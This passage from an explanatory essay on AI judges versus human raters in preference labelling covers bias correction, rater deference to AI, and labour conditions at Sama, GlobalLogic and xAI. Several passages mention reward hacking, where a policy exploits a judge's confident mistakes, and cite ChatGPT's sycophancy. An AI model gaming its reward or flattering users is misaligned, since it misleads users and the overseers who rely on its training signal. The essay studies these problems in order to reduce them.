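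*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies asking people which of two AI-generated labels is closer to the truth. This costs less than asking them for the right label. Some true labels are still essential, though. If their share is too small, the estimate does not converge to the right answer, however much data the developer collects.

### Sending the hard items to people

In routing, the AI judge labels most items, and people label those where it is likely to be wrong. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a method that Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2025 predicts how good a reward model each possible mixture of human and AI labels would produce, then picks a mixture. They tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several responses. It remained unclear whether the gains would carry over to a trained policy.

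The gains in label quality can be large. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled everything first and people then relabelled selected items. Human labels on 6% of the helpful-and-harmless dialogue data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels on 7% of the Reddit summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for new examples that resemble those its reward model got wrong or was unsure about. AI judges then label these examples, guided by a smaller set that people have verified.

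Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI system searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses as accurate or not. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Judged against careful human labels, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of ordinary raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

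By the same figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences routed to people. The other 125 or so were confident mistakes that no person saw. A policy trained on such labels could keep any trick that makes the judge confidently wrong. Sending people the items on which several judges disagree has the same weakness because, as Kohli found, judges that share an error do not disagree about it.

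Routing can also make a bias correction inaccurate. In the fact-checking data, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences sent to people and 8% of the rest, so an overall error rate estimated from the human labels would be far too high. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge whose errors cancel out overall can still be biased on the pairs a developer chooses to label. Suppose it overrates long answers by 10 points on programming questions and underrates them by 10 points on casual chat. The errors cancel when there are equal numbers of each. If the developer picks 80% programming questions because they seem more informative, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average.

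One solution is to choose pairs that help separate people's preferences from the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges, this reduced the estimated loss from using the resulting policy by 29.1% compared with a selection rule that ignored the bias.

### Auditing samples and writing principles

A random audit can find the confident mistakes that routing misses, because every label is equally likely to be checked, but it is much less likely to find rare ones. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, the 12 answers about former states made up 1.6% of the training questions. An audit of 100 random labels would include one or two of them on average, and about one audit in five would include none. A developer who suspects a particular kind of mistake should sample that kind separately.

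The audit also has to check the labels themselves. In Wu's experiment with reward models, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy score. With half of the labels corrupted, picking responses by reward was no better than picking at random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising. An audit also won't catch errors that fool the auditors. The evaluators who accepted invented quotations in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would probably have approved the same answers in an audit.

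People can also write the principles and leave every comparison to the AI, as Constitutional AI does for harmlessness. This is the cheapest arrangement because one page of principles can guide any number of labels. It works against faults that people can foresee and describe, such as flattery or dangerous advice, but not against faults nobody thought of or a judge that misapplies a clear rule. People could check whether the judge applies the principles as intended by labeling a few comparisons themselves.

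### AI help and deference to it

A developer can also have an AI assistant help people judge the items, instead of dividing the items between people and AI. The assistant can write a critique that points out a bug or a false quotation the rater would have missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. The human labels would then repeat the assistant's errors.

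Jain and colleagues measured this by showing raters different parts of the AI's work on the 280 difficult sentences. Without help, raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from accuracy without help. With this kind of help and a majority vote, routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall.

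Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because they ignored the arguments. Showing evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice. By a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

Deference is a particular problem for questions of judgment, where nobody can point to a right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Those who saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 were no faster than people working alone, but they felt more confident, and they adopted so many of the suggestions that the overall mix of tags changed significantly. They failed simple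 checks of understanding no more often than the others, so carelessness does not explain their deference. The AI also appeared more accurate when scored against their tags than against tags from people who had worked alone.

Seeing the AI judge's choices first can pull human raters towards them, which would ruin a bias correction. In the example about long answers, suppose this leads raters to pick the longer answer 60% of the time instead of 54%. The estimated bias would shrink from 9 points to 3, and the corrected figure would rise from 53% to 59%. Raters would also agree with the judge more often, making it look more trustworthy. The human labels used for a correction or an audit therefore have to come from people who have not seen the judge's verdict.

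Some raters defer to AI labels more readily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that an AI had labelled. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed its labels more often. They sometimes changed correct ones, but they were more accurate overall because they let fewer mistakes through. More than half of the participants did not answer the questions about attitudes, so the finding is tentative. Still, variety in raters' willingness to doubt the AI may be more useful for this work than variety in age or nationality.

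### Keeping the correction up to date

A correction fits the judge's errors on a particular set of responses, so it becomes outdated as training moves the policy towards responses that the judge still overrates. In the example about lists, the judge's average bias is 12 points when 40% of the policy's pairs contain a list. Because the judge overrates lists, the policy learns to write more of them. When 80% of pairs contain a list, the average bias is 24 points, and a developer who still subtracts 12 is rewarding lists again.

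Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found a similar problem when they trained judges on older models' answers to hard maths problems and tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. In all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods, accuracy was lower on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The decline could be steeper when a judge is used to train a policy, because training favours answers that the judge wrongly scores highly, whereas the answers in this study changed because different models wrote them.

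Recalculating the weights on the old human labels can help for a while. Xia and colleagues do this at every step in the version of the method that generates new responses during training. But large weights let a few pairs dominate the result, so the researchers restrict each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. A pair whose weight should be 4 therefore gets only 1.25. A wider range lowered the win rates, which suggests that unrestricted weights would have been too unstable to use.

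The effective number of labels shows when reweighting has stopped working. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 200 of 2,000 human-labelled pairs contain a list, reweighting them to match a policy that uses lists in 40% of pairs leaves an effective 1,000 labels. At 80%, it leaves about 310. A developer can track this number and buy new human labels when it falls too low, but can't use it to detect a habit that appears in none of the old pairs.

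Collecting 2,000 new labels in each of five rounds, at $1 per label, costs $10,000. Splitting a single set of 2,000 across the five rounds keeps the cost at $2,000, but it leaves 400 labels for each round and raises the standard error of the human estimate from 1.1 points to 2.5.

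## The people who rate: pay, harm, replacement and responsibility

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending passages of text to Kenya, where workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, torture, murder and suicide. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs the work from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI used the workers' labels to train a filter that detects harmful text, which it built into ChatGPT. The workers judged harm, a job that developers have since partly given to AI judges, but they did not compare answers as RLHF raters do.

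### The work in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco company that calls itself an "ethical AI" business, employed the workers. About three dozen people worked in teams on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama disputed much of their account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32–$2 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time |

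OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover benefits, supervisors and infrastructure. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

The disputed workload also matters for the quality of the labels. Some passages had well over 1,000 words, and 1,000 words take about four minutes to read. A worker has just over two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight at 70. If the figure of 250 is right, workers would have had to hurry through other passages to read the longest ones in full.

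All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a single passage. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that it had understood workers could opt out without penalty.

Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. The company had begun a separate pilot collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. The workers no longer had to read the disturbing text, but they lost a bonus of about $70 a month, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff, the staff replied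 that "it was a way to provide for our families".

### Dismissals at GlobalLogic and xAI

Google's American raters mostly work for contractors. One contractor, Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic, had about 1,800 people rating, labelling and training Google's AI products in early 2025, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports the union's claim that GlobalLogic banned discussion of wages on its internal forums and fired Ricardo Levario, who had circulated a survey about pay. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged staff to post memes and keep questions about money for one-on-one conversations. Google replied that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

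That August, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that managers told some of the workers the project was winding down, while others believed they were fired for complaining. Automation is a third possible reason, since Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* cites internal documents that reportedly show GlobalLogic developing it for raters' tasks. Two raters took claims of unfair dismissal to the US labour board, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

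These explanations are compatible, since a company can shrink a project and use the cuts to remove people who complain. The documents suggest that GlobalLogic meant to automate rating, but they don't suggest that AI had already taken over the work of these 200 people.

Elon Musk's company xAI seems to have replaced annotators with other people. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 annotators, a third of the team that trained its chatbot Grok. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* quotes the email telling staff that the company no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. According to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*, staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts. Those dismissed lost access to company systems at once, but xAI kept paying them until their contracts ended, or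 30 November at the latest. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science.

### Experts hired by the project

The industry has moved towards specialists. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI, which began with general labelling, had gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, and that OpenAI was turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, explains that AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work looks like because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good.

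The article follows a former journalist, whom it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. At Mercor she joined several hundred people who wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Nobody told her which company the work was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later said it was over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call, and she worked until she had to sleep.

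An expert's mistake in a list of criteria can do more damage than a wrong preference label, because judges may apply the same list to many answers. The lopsided medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study are an example.

Recruiting experts also narrows the pool of raters in ways that their degrees don't show. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with second jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A doctor with a full practice is less likely to have time for rating work.

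Companies also don't always use the expertise they recruit. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a biologist with a PhD describes doing the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. A non-specialist marked down an answer by another worker, a business specialist. Managers often advised people in that position to do more tasks to raise their average rather than appeal.

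### What AI judges spare people and what they take away

An AI judge can read thousands of descriptions of abuse without anyone suffering nightmares. This is the best argument for replacing human raters, and it applies to work like Sama's. Using an AI judge does not remove people entirely, though. In Constitutional AI, people wrote nearly a quarter of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a language model wrote the rest. If someone checked just 1% of the 182,831 AI labels, they would have to read about 1,800 comparisons.

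AI judges can also protect users' privacy. Cox (2026) found in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating possible replies. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of a user's earlier chats, including where the person may live. OpenAI filters the conversations first but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through.

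However, replacing human raters with AI also takes away paid work. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Those workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Krista Pawloski, who had worked there since 2008, reflected on its closing for the magazine In These Times in October 2026, under the title *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*.

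When AI judges replace raters, people also lose some say in how models behave. Project Lily's contractors help to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and an AI judge might share the model's tendency to flatter. But raters' influence was always limited. Some raters in the union study were frustrated that they could not give the detailed feedback that might have improved the tool. Raters who can only choose between two answers have little say over what the developer asks or how it uses their choice.

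Recruiting raters in many countries can bring in different judgments, but also cheap labour. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts the pay of GlobalLogic's American raters at $16 to $21 an hour, about ten times what Sama's workers took home. If a developer pays local rates, it may be recruiting in many countries as much for low wages as for variety.

### Paying people to hurry

The union study surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. It recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Not all respondents rated AI responses. The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour. Of the 69% who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents said they frequently skipped tasks or passed them on each week for this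 reason.

Some vendors stop paying raters when a task's time limit runs out. One worker described five-minute limits for checking videos that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At the $14 an hour some of these workers earned, that cuts the wage to $7, so a careful rater earns less per hour than one who guesses.

The study also reports that 87% of workers are "regularly" assigned tasks they lack training for, but this includes people who said it happened about once a month. The share who said it happened several times a week or more, 46%, is more telling.

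Google's rules made a related problem worse, according to the study. Raters used to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but from late 2024 Google encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who cannot check the medical content of an answer can still judge its tone and layout, and a model trained on such ratings can improve in those respects without becoming more accurate. The reward model in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues was in a similar position because it never saw the passage.

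Time pressure could contribute to reward hacking by making raters' errors more alike. Twenty people with an hour each might check an answer in twenty ways, but with five minutes each, most will probably judge it by its length, polish and confidence. Adding rushed raters would not remove that shared error. The evidence is indirect, because the survey recorded workers' opinions of their accuracy, not their actual mistakes. A developer could measure the effect by giving the same raters the same wrong answers under different time limits.

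### When "human" labels come from a chatbot

Hurried workers also have a reason to let a chatbot do the job. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text. They caution that the figure may not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

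No comparable figure seems to exist for today's preference raters, but the practice has continued. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that companies fired people for it all the time too. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

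Raters who use AI to do their work are hard to catch. One internal document tells the contractors who check others' work to judge the overall pattern and not to rely on AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Warning signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. But a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no wording to inspect, and fast work is a poor clue where employers demand speed.

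If raters consult the same chatbot, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose three people label each pair, and each has a 40% chance of copying the chatbot's choice. At least two of them will copy it on about 35% of pairs, which makes its choice the majority label there, even though the developer paid for three human opinions.

Copying can also distort a bias correction. In the earlier example, an AI judge picked the longer answer in 63% of pairs and people picked it in 54%. If 40% of the human labels were copies of that judge's choices, the "human" figure would rise to 57.6%, and the estimated bias would fall from 9 percentage points to 5.4. Copies from a different model would distort the estimate less, but they could still affect it because models share many errors.

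Deliberate sabotage is a smaller worry than honest raters copying from one chatbot, because raters who copy make the same errors. Another contractor told Cox about choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. If sabotage reverses 1% of labels, an answer that should win 80% of comparisons still wins 79.4%.

A total ban on AI tools also has drawbacks. The document that Cox describes forbids the checkers from using even Grammarly or AI translation, which probably falls hardest on people working in a second language. A possible compromise is to show raters search results and quotations without the AI's verdict, which helped raters in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

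### Proving that raters differ

Developers who want to show that their raters are varied have to ask them about age, ethnicity, religion or politics. Removing names may not keep the answers anonymous. Seven traits with four options each give 16,384 possible combinations, so if a panel of 145 people, the size that Sana and colleagues used, reports all seven, many members will have a combination that no one else on the panel shares. Publishing separate totals for each trait would reveal much less.

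A developer trying to prevent reward hacking may not need raters' personal details. It can test raters on answers with known faults and choose people who miss different faults. Claims about fairness to particular groups do require demographic data, which is a reason to keep the two purposes separate.

Detecting raters' use of AI raises a privacy problem. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend their method, which includes recording keystrokes, as a possible way to keep AI-generated answers out of human data. Katya had to install monitoring software before starting work. Raters who fear retaliation have good reason to dislike such tools, even if the tools improve the data.

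### Who answers for a bad reward

OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for its workers' pay and care, and Google said the same of Hitachi. But the US labour board ruled that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had enough control over other contract staff, who worked on Google Help and YouTube Music, to count as their employer. Alphabet was contesting this in court in early 2025.

It also makes sense to hold whoever controls the reward responsible for it. Raters see a few answers and a set of instructions. The developer chooses the human raters and AI judges, decides how to combine their verdicts, and can see what training does to the model. In the alignment-tampering experiment, raters correctly chose the better answers and still strengthened a bias, so it would make no sense to blame them. When ChatGPT became sycophantic, users had only said what they liked, and OpenAI had decided how to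 use their ratings.

Contractors have a narrower responsibility to deliver the kind of labels they sold. A contractor that supplies chatbot output as human judgment has misled its client. But a developer that sets impossible deadlines has helped cause the problem, and it can audit the labels before using them.

Unclear instructions can leave a rater making a decision that belongs to the developer. One of Sama's workers asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence when a victim's consent became ambiguous partway through. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply. Any label she chose would have looked like her own judgment, although OpenAI was responsible for providing the missing rule.

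### What companies disclose

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in 2022 reported how many contractors supplied the labels and how often they agreed. Companies often publish less about their commercial models. OpenAI did not name its outsourcing companies when Perrigo asked about Sama, and it did not state in its GPT-5 system card who or what scored responses for sycophancy. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. The number of contractors working on Google's AI is not public, but The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of up to 12,000 from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters.

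Google has also played down what raters do. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said that ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Raters would still have some influence if a company used their ratings to decide which version to release, because it would be selecting for whatever raters like, including their mistakes.

Naming vendors would help outsiders hold companies accountable for working conditions. To judge the reward, outsiders would need to know what share of the labels came from people, how much time raters had, what AI help they could use and how the developer handled disagreement. Developers could disclose all of this without identifying individual raters.

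### What workers and companies propose

The union study mainly calls for data workers to be free to organise and bargain without fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. GlobalLogic's employees asked for fairer pay and job security in April 2025. In the survey, 63% of workers wanted paid time to recover from distressing material and 51% wanted better health insurance. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer on Google projects, suggests limiting work with such material to between six months and a year, then moving people to other jobs at the same pay. This would have addressed the complaint of Sama's workers that relief from the material came with a pay cut.

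Companies rely more on rules for their suppliers. Google says it audits contractors against a code of conduct, and these audits could uncover abuses that no individual worker can safely report. But the client also influences deadlines. One worker recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs. An audit that didn't examine those time targets would miss a likely cause of careless labels.

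Letting raters speak up about problems could improve the training reward as well as their jobs. An AI fact-checker in Florida told the study's researchers that instructions were often revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that they caused 75% of poor or unusable work. The people who apply the instructions are usually the first to see where they fail, but confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal discourage them from saying so.
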